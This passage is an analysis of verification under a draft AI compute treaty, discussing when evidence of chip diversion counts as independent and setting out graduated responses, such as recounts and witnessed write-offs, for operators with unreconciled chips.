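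Several detection methods could fail for the same reason. A government that wanted a secret data center could choose loyal staff, supply electricity from a military base and keep the site off ordinary networks. Small size also weakens several methods at once, because a small site uses little power, employs few people and produces little traffic. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They claim that the layers of detection are independent for projects with thousands of chips, but that does not show the layers would be independent for a project with 100.

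Officials can test whether two kinds of evidence should count separately by asking who could falsify both. An operator controls his own register, power meters and job logs, so agreement among them is worth little more than any one of them alone. A foreign manufacturer's sales list and an international inspector's reading are much stronger together, because a diverter would have to deceive or corrupt two organisations with different interests. A looser limit is reasonable where the additional evidence is independent in this way and has worked in trials with deliberately hidden chips. Until then, power monitoring and intelligence are better reasons to investigate particular operators than to relax the limit for everyone.

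### Consequences short of an accusation

If a single limit decided guilt, officials would have to choose between accusing honest operators and ignoring thieves. With several limits, they can begin mild responses early, because a mild response to an honest operator does little harm. The table shows how this might work for the operator with 100,000 chips and about 20 honest losses a year.

| Unreconciled chips | Response |
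|---|---|
| 1 to 28 | The operator explains each one as far as possible, and manufacturers, repairers and customs officers receive the serial numbers |
| 29 to 35 | Staff repeat the full count with an inspector present, and the accounts close quarterly for the next year |
| 36 or more | Inspectors witness every write-off and shipment, and officials approve each new delivery individually |

The second and third levels start at two of the Poisson test's alarm thresholds, so an honest operator would rarely reach either. An operator who had diverted 16 chips would almost certainly reach the second level, where the extra counts would give inspectors more chances to discover a continuing theft.

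None of these steps requires anyone to claim that the operator has diverted a chip. They also fit powers already in the draft treaty. The draft presumes approval for chip sales within and between member countries, and officials could suspend that presumption for one operator until its accounts improved. They could also ask the operator to move its chips into fewer buildings. If officials could no longer verify what the chips were doing, the draft would require the operator to switch them off.

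The response to a discrepancy should depend on whether the operator reported it, as well as on its size. An operator who reports 30 missing chips has at least told the truth about them, while one who reports none has given a false account if an inspector then finds three missing. The second operator should go straight to the third level, because otherwise operators would learn to underreport.

Refusing to cooperate needs its own consequence. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a procedural violation, and note that nuclear inspectors can treat it as a sign of something worse. Officials could then respond to a refusal to open a warehouse without having to prove what was inside.

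Governments might also want an operator to switch off one working chip for each missing chip above the limit until the missing chip is found. This would keep the country's total computing power within any agreed cap and give the operator a reason to keep searching. It would do little to stop a secret project, because a government could give up 1,000 monitored chips in exchange for 1,000 unmonitored ones. Remote switches would also be dangerous if one country could use them against another, so Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any use of them.

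Requiring approval for the milder steps could be a mistake. The draft's executive council would initially consist of the United States and China, would decide by consensus and could veto the technical body's decisions. Either country might be tempted to protect its own companies. If the treaty stated in advance that 29 missing chips would trigger a recount, inspectors could begin without either government having to agree that the other's suspicion was justified.
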